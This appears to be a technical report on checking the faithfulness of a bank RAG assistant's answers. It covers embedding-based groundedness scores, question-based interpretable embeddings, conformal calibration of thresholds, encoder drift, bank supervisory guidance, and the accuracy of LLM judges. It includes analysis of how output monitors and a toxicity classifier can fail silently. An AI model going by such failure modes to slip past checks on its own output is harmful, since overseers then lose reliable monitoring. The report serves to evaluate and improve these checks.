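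Embeddings are easiest to read when they consist of answers to yes/no questions. QA-Emb has a language model write questions such as "Is the text about sports?", and each coordinate is 1 for yes or 0 for no. CQG-MBQA makes the questions more distinctive by sorting texts into clusters and having a language model write questions that get a yes for one cluster and a no for the others. The cosine similarity of two texts then depends only on how many yes answers each gets and how many they share. If one text gets 40 yes answers, the other gets 50, and they share 36, their similarity is 36 / √(40 × 50), or 0.80. A reviewer could in principle read all 36 shared questions.

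In practice, the lists of questions get long. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) proposed shortening them by arranging the questions in four levels. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each into five, and repeated the split twice more, with new questions at every level. An entailment model then linked each specific question to the broader one it most likely implies. A reviewer can read the broad questions while the embedding still uses the specific ones.

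| Embedding | Questions | Sentence similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 |
| Level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 |
| Level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 |
| AnglE, an ordinary encoder | none | 85.9 | 56.2 |

The similarity column gives the correlation with human ratings, and the search column measures how highly the relevant documents rank. Both have a maximum of 100. Oda and colleagues measure reading load by the number of questions answered yes for both texts. This number rises steeply between levels 3 and 4 while quality hardly improves, so they consider level 3 the best compromise for general use. For search, even level 4 does worse than the word-counting method BM25, which scored 43.2. A bank could therefore use these embeddings to explain a comparison, but probably not to fetch the passages.

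One of their examples compares a search query about when blood pressure is too low with a passage about readings of 90/60. For both texts, the answer to whether the text concerns health is yes, which helps explain why they are similar. The answer to the question about accepted blood pressure thresholds is no for the query and yes for the passage. A reviewer looking for errors should start with the questions whose answers differ. "Does the text mention a charge that customers must pay?" would separate c2 from a2, but a general set of questions may not include it, so a bank would have to add such questions itself.

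The answers need explaining too. A small network, trained on about 100 texts labelled by GPT-4o-mini, predicts each answer from the text's ordinary embedding. If that embedding barely changes when a "not" is added, the predicted answer may well be wrong, and the reviewer sees only "yes". The broad questions also introduce errors. For many pairs of levels, a little over two thirds of the specific questions clearly implied their broader replacement, according to an entailment model. Oda and colleagues checked only a sample of questions by hand and call for a fuller human evaluation.

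### Plots of a whole collection

A bank also wants to know where its assistant does badly in general. HCAT, the framework by Sudjianto and colleagues, answers this with a map of the document collection:

1. Embed the documents, reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and sort them into clusters. Each cluster counts as a topic.
2. Draw documents from every cluster, either in proportion to its size or with extra weight on important topics.
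3. Have a language model write questions from these documents. They should include simple factual questions, questions that need several documents, questions that need reasoning, and yes/no or multiple-choice questions.
4. Score the assistant's answers, and plot the scores by topic with one point per question. Low points mark possible weaknesses.
5. Repeat the analysis for combinations, such as topic and type of question.

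The last step can find problems that the fourth one hides. Suppose the bank asks 50 questions on each of two topics and gets these average groundedness scores:

| Topic | 40 simple questions | 10 questions needing several documents | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Closing accounts | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The overall averages are close together, but the assistant's scores drop sharply on fee questions that need several documents.

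Those answers may still be good. A correct answer that combines several documents can score low because no single sentence in them matches it. Typical similarities may also differ between topics because the documents are written differently. Assuming that high-scoring answers are correct is a worse error. If the assistant got every withdrawal charge wrong in the way a2 does, the scores would stay around 0.84 and the plot would show no weakness. The plots are good for choosing which answers to read first, provided that reviewers also read some with high scores.

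Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that poor topics weaken the method, since an overly broad cluster can leave parts of the collection untested. The encoder also affects the topics. If it places documents on student fees and business fees close together, they may form one topic, and the average may hide a problem with student fees.

### How far the score is really interpretable

Embedding scores are partly interpretable. Everything after the encoder is simple arithmetic, so a reviewer can trace a groundedness score of 0.875 back to two cosines and the sentences they compare. The encoder's own computation is much less clear. Nobody can say in words what the 1,024 or 4,096 coordinates of an ordinary encoder stand for.

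Attribution methods examine the encoder's internals, but they may not give a unique explanation of a score. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no current method is guaranteed to be faithful, in the sense of correctly representing how the encoder arrived at its score. They advise treating each explanation as one piece of evidence. The evidence is stronger when several methods agree, as they do in finding that similarity models are not sensitive enough to negation.

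Even a perfect explanation wouldn't make the score a better measure of support. In the example above, the explanation correctly attributes 0.81 of the 0.84 score to the subject and −0.07 to the prices, but 0.84 is still too high for a false sentence. An explanation can help in such a case, but only because the reviewer then makes a judgment that isn't part of the score.

The reviewer also depends on the software finding the right passage. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LongEval* on summaries of science fiction stories. They marked the story sentence that best supported each of 125 clauses from human-written summaries, then checked how often different methods ranked that sentence among their top matches.

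| Method | Right sentence in top 3 | Right sentence in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SuperPAL, trained to link summaries to sources | 61% | 77% |
| BM25, based on shared words | 38% | 56% |
| SIM, based on sentence embeddings | 37% | 60% |
| BERTScore | 30% | 46% |
| DPR, an embedding method for search | 29% | 41% |

Even with three picks, the embedding methods missed the best sentence more than half the time, and they did about as well as counting shared words or worse. A bank's short product descriptions should be easier, because these stories are around 5,000 words long and the summaries rarely repeat their wording. The encoders also date from 2020 or earlier. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the highlighted sentence as *the* source of a statement.

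### Experiments with human reviewers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people checked generated text with and without an explanation of an embedding score. The closest study is by Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, who showed 41 people explanations for ten pairs of sentences and asked them to predict whether an encoder had rated each pair similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Most of the participants had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics.

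People predicted the encoder's rating significantly better with analogies, or with a method that used pairs of words, than with the three alternatives. The version that weighted each word separately did worst on short sentences, which supports the argument for pairs. But participants also saw the predicted distance with the word-based explanations, and the encoder's distances with the analogies, so these numbers may account for part of the success. Predicting that an encoder will rate a2 and c2 as similar is also a different skill from noticing that a2 is false.

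Other experiments tested explanations that resemble a display of matching words. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight facts in a question and use the same colours where those facts reappeared in the answer. They gave 63 students at most two minutes to judge each answer to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

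| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right verdict on correct answers | 84% | 79% |
| Right verdict on wrong answers | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made people faster and more inclined to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Given these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. A working assistant should meet that condition easily. But if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, reviewers would miss about 23 of them with highlights and 14 without, even though highlights would raise their overall accuracy. A bank that employs reviewers to catch errors would therefore be better off without highlights.

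*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared passages with other kinds of help. In the study, 162 people checked facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last row below is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates.

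| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the explanations clearly led people to accept more wrong answers. The prompt had told the language model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, so a more neutral explanation might do less damage. The three paragraphs saved over a quarter of the time without this problem, which is fairly encouraging for groundedness scores, since they can also supply passages without a verdict. People seemed to do a little worse with paragraphs than with the full article when the answer was a list or a summary, though this could be due to chance.

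Showing people the source passage can also make them more accurate. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that locates evidence on the web page itself. Among 92 users, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and the average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. For evidence in text, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% and the time stayed at 70 seconds. Some tasks involved navigating a page, so the figures don't measure error detection alone. It may matter that users saw the evidence with its surrounding text.

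Krishna and colleagues found almost no benefit from highlights in long documents. They altered 50 summary clauses by changing a name or adding a negation, mixed them with 50 unaltered ones, and hired annotators to find the errors. Accuracy was 93% without highlights in the story, 92% with highlights from SuperPAL, and 92% with highlights the researchers chose by hand. The median times were 41, 48 and 40 seconds, respectively. Highlights did save time on the first five clauses of a summary, before the annotators knew the story (85 seconds with SuperPAL, against 116 without). A bank's reviewers may be unfamiliar with the source text more often, since each answer can draw on different documents.

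Five annotators who had used highlights on machine-written summaries said the highlights helped most when a clause was correct and nearly copied from the source. When a clause was wrong, they had to search the document for names and synonyms to be sure nothing supported it. A similarity display has the same limit. If the best match for a sentence is irrelevant, either the documents don't support the sentence or the encoder missed the passage that does, and the reviewer needs the full documents and a search box to find out which.

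## Setting thresholds from human judgements

Reviewers can't read every answer, so a bank needs a rule for which answers to send, block or show to a person. A groundedness score of 0.8 isn't enough to set that rule, because it is an average of cosines and isn't calculated from how often people find such answers faithful. To learn that, the bank has to collect answers with scores near 0.8 and have people judge them. If reviewers find 12 of 24 faithful, a score of 0.8 means a 50% chance of being faithful, at least for this encoder, these documents and these questions.

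HCAT does this for the whole range of scores in two stages. The first turns a score into the probability that a person would call the answer faithful. The second turns that probability into a set of possible verdicts. If the set is unclear, a person reviews the answer.

### From a score to a probability

The first stage needs a sample of answers that have both a score and a human verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, Sudjianto and colleagues suggest logistic regression, also known as Platt scaling:

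p(faithful) = σ(a·s + b)

Here, s is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. Fitting chooses a and b so that the probabilities match the verdicts as closely as possible. Suppose the bank gets a = 20 and b = −16. A score of 0.80 then gives a probability of 0.50. The bank's reply about the student account scored 0.875, which gives a probability of 0.82. An 80% probability requires a score of about 0.87.

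Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never falls as the score rises, without assuming an S-shaped curve. Suppose five answers score 0.70, 0.76, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and reviewers call the second, fourth and fifth faithful. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the five fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are far too extreme to base on five answers, so this method needs more data than logistic regression.

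Tacheny tested both methods on sentence similarity, using 5,749 rated pairs to fit a separate curve for each of six encoders. With raw cosines and a threshold of 0.8, between 29% and 73% of the accepted pairs had human ratings of 0.8 or higher, depending on the encoder. With the sigmoid curves, the share was between 80% and 85% for all six. The sigmoid worked poorly only at the top of the scale, where no pair's calibrated score reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

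The calibration curves produced scores that were too low on two other datasets, where people had rated pairs under different instructions. For the three encoders whose raw cosines already matched the ratings well, calibration made the match worse. A bank therefore can't use someone else's curve, especially one fitted to similarity ratings when it wants to estimate faithfulness.

The share of unfaithful answers in the sample also matters. Suppose the bank chose difficult questions, so half the answers in its sample were unfaithful, while only 5% of its answers to real customers are. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful answers are each distributed the same way in both settings, a score of 0.80 that means a 50% chance of being faithful in the sample means a 95% chance among answers to real customers. HCAT uses a language model to write the test questions, so the share of unfaithful answers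 in its sample could easily differ from the share in the bank's ordinary traffic.

Calibration also can't make a poor score informative. Both methods preserve the order of the answers, apart from ties, so the AUC stays about the same. If unfaithful answers score as high as faithful ones and 90% of answers are faithful, the fitted curve will be flat and give every answer a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help find the unfaithful answers.

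### From a probability to a set of verdicts

The second stage uses split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's outputs into sets with a known chance of containing the right answer. It needs n more labelled answers that were not used in the first stage, because the fitted curve would look too accurate on the data it was fitted to. The bank also chooses an error rate α, for example 0.1.

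1. For each labelled answer, take 1 minus the probability that the first stage gave to the reviewer's actual verdict. This nonconformity score is high when the verdict was a surprise.
2. Let q be the quantile of these scores at the level ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new answer, include every verdict whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the level is 90/99, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.62, a verdict needs a probability of at least 0.38 to enter the set.

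| Groundedness | Probability of "faithful" | Probability of "unfaithful" | Verdict set | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.88 | unfaithful | The bank blocks the answer |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | both | A person decides |
| 0.875 | 0.82 | 0.18 | faithful | The customer gets the answer |

The last row is the assistant's reply, which wrongly tells a student that cash withdrawals abroad are free. The method sends it out without review.

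If the first stage fits well, q may be below 0.5, which means a set can be empty. With q = 0.30, a verdict needs a probability of at least 0.70, so an answer whose likelier verdict has a probability of 0.55 gets neither. Sudjianto and colleagues also treat this as uncertainty and suggest further review.

The paper divides by n + 1 in step 2, where the standard formula divides by n. This makes no difference if the software picks the 90th smallest score, but software that interpolates between neighbouring scores would set q slightly too low. The error matters more with very small samples. With n = 8 and α = 0.1, the standard level is 9/8, which is above 1, so every answer should get both verdicts. The paper's version would instead set q to the highest of the eight scores, which is too low.

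### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, so that all 100 are interchangeable. Its nonconformity score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the verdict set contains the verdict a reviewer would give. The share of cases where this happens is called coverage. The argument works for any encoder and any score, however bad. This is the method's main attraction, but also its main weakness, because 90% coverage doesn't show that the score is any good.

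The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples and over topics. With 99 labelled answers, the true coverage for a particular calibration sample will usually be between 83% and 95%. Coverage could also vary by topic, for example 97% for questions about fees and 60% for questions about withdrawals.

Coverage also counts a set with both verdicts as correct, since it must include the right one. At 90% coverage, if 400 of 1,000 answers get both verdicts, all 100 permitted misses may fall among the other 600. One in six automatic verdicts would then be wrong, even though coverage is still 90%. Sudjianto and colleagues say that a set with one verdict indicates high confidence, but the guarantee doesn't give such sets a 90% chance of being right.

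The coverage guarantee can hold even for a method that detects no unfaithful answers. If 95% of answers are faithful, a method that always returns "faithful" has 95% coverage.

A bank could avoid this by calibrating on hallucinations alone, so that the guarantee applies to the detection rate. But a check can then catch every hallucination by flagging every answer. Sinha calibrated this way, and on HaluEval the check came close to its target while flagging every faithful answer. Sinha calls such a guarantee "operationally meaningless". Kadadekar's thresholds for unsafe answers also came close to their target while holding back most safe answers.

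Coverage therefore has to be reported with the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of answers that go to a person. Sudjianto and colleagues give none of these for HCAT, although they mention that analysts can examine both kinds of error, and they illustrate the two stages with a plot for groundedness. HCAT's calibration is a reasonable proposal, but its results on real answers are unknown.

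### Conformal filtering in RAG systems

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a conformal threshold for deciding which passages a RAG system keeps before its language model writes an answer. They embedded questions and passages with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then used passages labelled as relevant to set a cosine threshold that would keep a chosen share of relevant passages.

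On two collections of documents, coverage met or slightly exceeded every target between 60% and 95%, even though the calibration and test questions were on different topics. At the 95% target, the filter removed 22% of the text in one collection. Dropping passages at random would remove only about 5% at the same target, so the scores were informative. Answer quality also rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale up to 1. A language model supplied the relevance labels and people checked a tenth of them, so the guarantee applies to relevance as the model labelled it.

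Thresholds picked by hand did worse than the conformal threshold. A cosine threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant passages on average and one of 0.60 kept 43%, with large differences between questions. The conformal threshold is also a single cosine value for all questions, so it ensures the intended share only on average, and some questions may still lose most of their relevant passages.

*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) reports less reliable results on 13 datasets using BM25, a word-counting method. With α = 0.1, about 90% of questions should have had at least one passage above the threshold. The share was between 83% and 98% on eleven datasets, but only 61% and 76% on two with financial questions. BM25 often failed to include the right passage among the ten it fetched, so the calibration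 sample did not represent those questions properly. Filtering then lowered the share of answers consistent with the reference from 65% to 50% on one financial dataset and from 60% to 50% on the other.

Geissler and colleagues also misstate their guarantee as a 90% chance that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source. Their threshold actually ensures that 90% of passages from the right source score above it. Suppose there are 100 right passages and 900 wrong ones, and the threshold accepts 90 of the right ones and 270 of the wrong ones. The actual guarantee holds, but only a quarter of the accepted passages are right. It would be easy to make the same mistake when describing a threshold for faithful answers.

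*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) examined a method that splits an answer into single claims, scores each one, and deletes those at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the method first finds, for each labelled question, the lowest value that leaves only true claims. If four claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the third is false, that value is 0.6, which also deletes the true claim at 0.5. The threshold for new questions is the conformal quantile of these values. It guarantees with probability 1 − α that every remaining claim is true.

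With 19 labelled questions and α = 0.1, the quantile is the second-highest of the 19 values, so two questions with convincing false claims are enough to set a strict threshold for every answer. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets the method deleted most of the true claims and often left nothing. An empty answer counts as factual, so the usual measure of success doesn't reveal this. They also report how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

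Further tests violated the assumption that new cases resemble the labelled ones. In one test, the labelled claims came from GPT-4 while a smaller open model wrote the answers. Factuality could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some entailment-based scores seemed to withstand the change with one model, but using them deleted many more true claims, and the result did not hold for the other models.

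In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share rose. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data restored factuality but left many more answers empty. The test is harsh because it used only false claims that a language model judged it might have written. The scores came from entailment models and language models, not embeddings, but the conformal step depends on the same assumption for any score. If a bank changes its assistant's language model, the old calibration will probably be unreliable until the bank has labelled some of the new answers.

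### Default thresholds in evaluation software

Many users will never calibrate a threshold, so the software's defaults matter. *Evaluators*, the documentation for the testing tool H2O Sonar, gives a default of 0.75 for groundedness. The tool comes from H2O.ai, where three of HCAT's five authors work. H2O Sonar uses the encoder bge-small-en to compute the stricter version of the score, the lowest of the sentences' best matches. If that encoder gave the cosines from the earlier example, the bank's reply would score 0.84 and pass.

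Users can change the default, but it seems to come from convention rather than calibration. The tool also uses 0.75 for toxicity, bias, and a hallucination score from a different kind of model, and a single number is unlikely to suit them all. It compares the threshold with a model's *average* score over all test questions, which can hide a few badly supported answers, just as a long answer can hide one bad sentence.

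Copying a default threshold to another encoder is even riskier. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which compares pieces of program code, a cosine similarity of 0.71 indicates a strong match under BGE-small, but the comparable threshold for E5-small is about 0.92.

### Moving a threshold to a new encoder

Encoders change often because developers release better ones or withdraw old ones. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) adjusted the thresholds of a cache, a store of earlier answers that the system reuses for similar questions, when switching from the encoder MiniLM to gte-base, whose typical cosines are much higher. It replaced each MiniLM threshold with the value that exceeded the same share of cosines with gte-base. One threshold rose from 0.86 to 0.94. This method requires no human labels and is a sensible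 first step, but it only keeps the share of matches roughly constant. In a faithfulness check, it would keep the number of flagged answers about the same without showing that the new encoder flags the bad ones.

The scores don't always shift much after an upgrade. *PoTAS* (2026) compares the scores of the best match for each search query before and after two upgrades, using images and their captions. The old and new scores had nearly the same distribution when both the query and the results were text, but differed more for searches between text and images. A text threshold might therefore still work after an upgrade, though two upgrades and one dataset are too little evidence to rely on.

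### A reported collapse after a tiny shift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They trained a logistic regression on embeddings from Qwen language models to recognise toxic comments, then added noise to the embeddings of the test comments to imitate a model update. The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50 once the noise reached roughly 0.02, which they describe as a shift of about 1°. They conclude that any model update could silently disable a safety classifier.

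The shift was much larger than 1°. The formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to *each* of 896 coordinates. The length of the whole noise vector is then about

0.02 × √896 = 0.60

while the embedding has length 1. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so the angle between the old and new embedding is arctan(0.60), or about 31°. The coordinates of an embedding of length 1 also average no more than 0.033 in size (measured as a root mean square), so noise of 0.02 is substantial for each of them.

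This noise should hurt the classifier, but a fall to chance is a larger drop than the paper's own estimate implies. Its appendix estimates the variance of the noise in the classifier's output at about 0.36 when the typical output is 1. If the outputs are normally distributed, noise of that size should lower an AUC of 0.87 to about 0.81.

The figure of 1° does fit a second kind of drift in the paper, which adds one fixed vector v of length 0.02 to every embedding. But this should barely affect the AUC. For an embedding z, the classifier's output becomes

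w · (z + v) + b = (w · z + b) + w · v

The extra term w · v is the same for every comment, so it doesn't change their order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards makes only a tiny difference, as does standardising the coordinates, which is a linear step. A fixed threshold could still fail, because all the outputs move up or down together. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that every kind of drift they tried, at its largest size, reduced the AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52. For the fixed vector, the most likely explanation is an error in the experiment, such as preparing the altered embeddings differently from the training data.

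The paper also claims that instruction tuning makes such classifiers more fragile. It compares a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference in size could also explain the greater fragility.

Its warning about monitoring is more useful. Accuracy fell to 52%, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A broken classifier can still produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a bank that monitored only confidence might miss the failure, which takes labelled examples to detect.

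### How far real encoder changes move embeddings

Sahoo and colleagues simulated all their drift and acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. *IVF-TQ* (2026), a paper on vector search, measured real changes by embedding the same web passages with different encoders and computing the cosine between each passage's old and new embeddings. The table shows these measurements beside the simulated changes, with the angles calculated from the cosines.

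| Change | Cosine between old and new | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector of length 0.02 | 0.9998 | 1° |
| Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates | 0.86 | 31° |
| MiniLM with 6 layers to MiniLM with 12 | 0.51 | 59° |
| MiniLM with 6 layers to BGE-small | 0.24 | 76° |

Replacing the encoder can therefore shift embeddings much more than the noise that caused the reported collapse. But these swaps were between separately released encoders, and a minor update to one model may shift its embeddings less.

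A new encoder can be just as good as the old one and give the same scores even when the angle between their embeddings is large. Suppose the new encoder applied the same rotation to every old embedding, turning each by 60°. Every cosine between two *new* embeddings would equal the old one, so groundedness scores and their thresholds would stay valid. But a safe prototype or classifier from the old encoder would be useless, because it would still refer to the old directions. Comparing new answers with document embeddings stored from the old encoder would fail for the same reason, and faithful answers could look unsupported.

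Some search systems avoid re-embedding all their documents by translating each new vector into the old encoder's space. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), one such method, Drift-Adapter, reportedly keeps 95% to 99% of the search quality of full re-embedding. That may be good enough for fetching passages, but a faithfulness threshold depends on the level of the cosines, and this result doesn't show that the level stays the same.

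The safest course after a change of encoder is to embed everything again and repeat both stages of the calibration. If the bank has kept the text of its labelled answers and of the passages they relied on, it can reuse the human verdicts, which are about the texts, and recalculate only the scores. It needs new verdicts when the answers themselves change because of a new language model, new documents or different questions. The bank should draw the answers for these verdicts at random from all traffic. If people judge only the answers that the method already scores as uncertain, they will never see a confident mistake like the one about free withdrawals.

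## Embedding scores compared with language-model judges and other methods

Instead of computing a cosine, the bank could show a language model the sentences c2 and a2 and ask whether the document supports the answer. A current model would almost certainly reply that it doesn't. Sudjianto and colleagues considered this kind of judge and still recommended embedding scores. Their case for regulated industries has four premises:

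1. A bank must be able to inspect and explain the methods it uses to validate a model.
2. Language-model judges are opaque, and may share misconceptions with the models they grade.
3. Embedding scores and entailment probabilities are transparent.
4. Calibration ties these scores to human judgement.

The argument dates from 2024, and both the rules for banks and the available judges have changed since then.

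### What US bank regulators expect

When HCAT appeared, the main US guidance on validating models was from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, replaced it in April. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks themselves) because they are novel and rapidly evolving, but non-generative AI is still covered.

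The guidance excludes generative models, so it leaves out both a bank's assistant and a language-model judge. It seems to cover encoders and entailment models, because they produce numbers instead of text. On this reading, HCAT's scores would need more formal validation than the judges they were meant to replace.

The guidance only partly supports the premise about inspection. Validators should examine a model's design, but where theoretical analysis isn't practical, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. They should also compare its outputs with real outcomes. By these standards, an opaque checker with good evidence of accuracy could do better than a transparent formula with poor results. The guidance isn't enforceable and is mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

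The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk-management obligations still apply to generative tools, and that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence. It suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is.

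According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, the framework sets no requirements for banks. Examiners may find model-risk principles useful for generative systems if they allow for outputs that vary between runs. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause material harm, which an average groundedness score can easily miss. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

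### What a person can check

In an embedding score, only the arithmetic after the encoder is easy to follow. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has about eight billion parameters, as many as some language models used as judges, and entailment models are also neural networks. HCAT's transparent and opaque methods therefore use much the same technology.

*A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2024) compares five ways of judging whether an answer is relevant to a question: a yes-or-no verdict from a language model, a grade, a count of the subtopics covered, a choice between two answers, and cosine similarity to an example of a good answer. A person can audit the yes-or-no verdict by answering the same question. Embeddings are at a disadvantage here because "we cannot expect a human assessor to generate an embedding", so an auditor can only check whether the cosines agree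 with another method's verdicts. Arabzadeh and Clarke did not test correctness, but the same objection applies to a faithfulness score.

HCAT reports the best-matching sentence along with the score, which gives the reviewer more to check than a bare number would. But the reviewer still has to decide whether c2 supports a2, which is the question a language-model judge would have answered.

How much a reviewer has to work with depends largely on what the software keeps. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) contrasts detectors that return one score for an answer, detectors that highlight suspicious fragments, and its own method, which also links each fragment to evidence in the context. A similarity score with its matching sentence gives a reviewer more to work with than a judge that returns only "unsupported", but less than a judge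 that returns the claim, the passage and the verdict.

### How accurate current judges and checkers are

The most useful public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a test set of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, where each claim has a source document and a human label. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

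In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) recorded the leaderboard as of 15 November. Decision models, which pick an answer from a fixed list and give a probability without writing any text, held the top five places. The best, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.5%, and a smaller version with nine billion parameters reached 77.8%. GauntletScore, the product of Hobbs and Hinson's own company, queries three models from different providers and also scored 79.5%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of its three models, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% alone, compared with 80.0% for the whole system, a difference that could easily be chance.

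The scores behind these averages differ widely between datasets. These six leading systems and GauntletScore scored 87% to 90.5% on RAGTruth but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA. The similarity-based check that Sinha tested on RAGTruth had a balanced accuracy of 53%, calculated from its error rates. Sinha scored whole answers rather than single claims and set the threshold for high detection, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap of over 30 points.

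Even the better checkers leave reviewers with a lot of work. GauntletScore's two faster models each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with these rates would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 108 supported claims.

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev 1.13.0, a commercial decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. GPT-6 Astra had to reply with a one-word verdict. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

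| | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Detection rate for unsupported claims | 76.8% | 85.9% |
| False alarm rate | about 18% | about 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

A bank that worries most about false statements reaching customers might pay for GPT-6 Astra, and one with few reviewers might prefer Jev. Letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer raised the cost to $10.70 but improved balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt still told the model not to include reasoning in its reply, so a prompt that asks for reasoning might do better.

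Small dedicated checkers have been nearly as accurate as general judges for some time. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a MiniCheck model was right on 83.1% of about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies, and GPT-4o on 84.3%. Financial text is harder for these checkers. *FISCAL* (2025) trained MiniCheck-7B further on artificial financial claims. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on claims generated in the same way, but only from 69% to 76% on one outside financial benchmark and from 59% to 63% on another. A bank that trains its own checker should therefore also test it on real answers, not just on examples like its training data.

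Most methods score higher on artificial errors than on natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors. All five had F1 scores above 0.8 on HaluEval's artificial errors, but none reached 0.7 on errors that RAG systems had made without being prompted to make them. A language-model judge often did as well as detectors trained on labelled examples. For all five, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts longer than 5,000 characters than on short ones.

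### The judges' own biases and shared mistakes

In HCAT, Sudjianto and colleagues raise a reasonable concern about language-model judges, but they don't measure the problem. Judges have three known problems, according to Do Rosario and Atef: the order of the options can change their verdicts, they favour longer answers, and they favour text they wrote themselves. Order effects mostly matter when a judge compares two answers, so they are a smaller concern when it checks one claim against one passage.

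The wording of the question is a bigger problem for faithfulness checks. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), Jev's AUC on RAGTruth was 0.79 with a general question and 0.88 with a question about faithfulness, although the wording made little difference on two other benchmarks. Jev also gave fairly high hallucination scores, 0.61 to 0.78, to a conversation in which the final reply mentioned an invented report and then retracted it. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that adding examples to the prompt significantly improved language models' verdicts. Before publishing, Do Rosario and Atef discovered that they had told only Jev to reject claims with wrong names, so they corrected GPT-6 Astra's prompt and reran the test. An oversight like this could change which of two systems scores higher when they are half a point apart.

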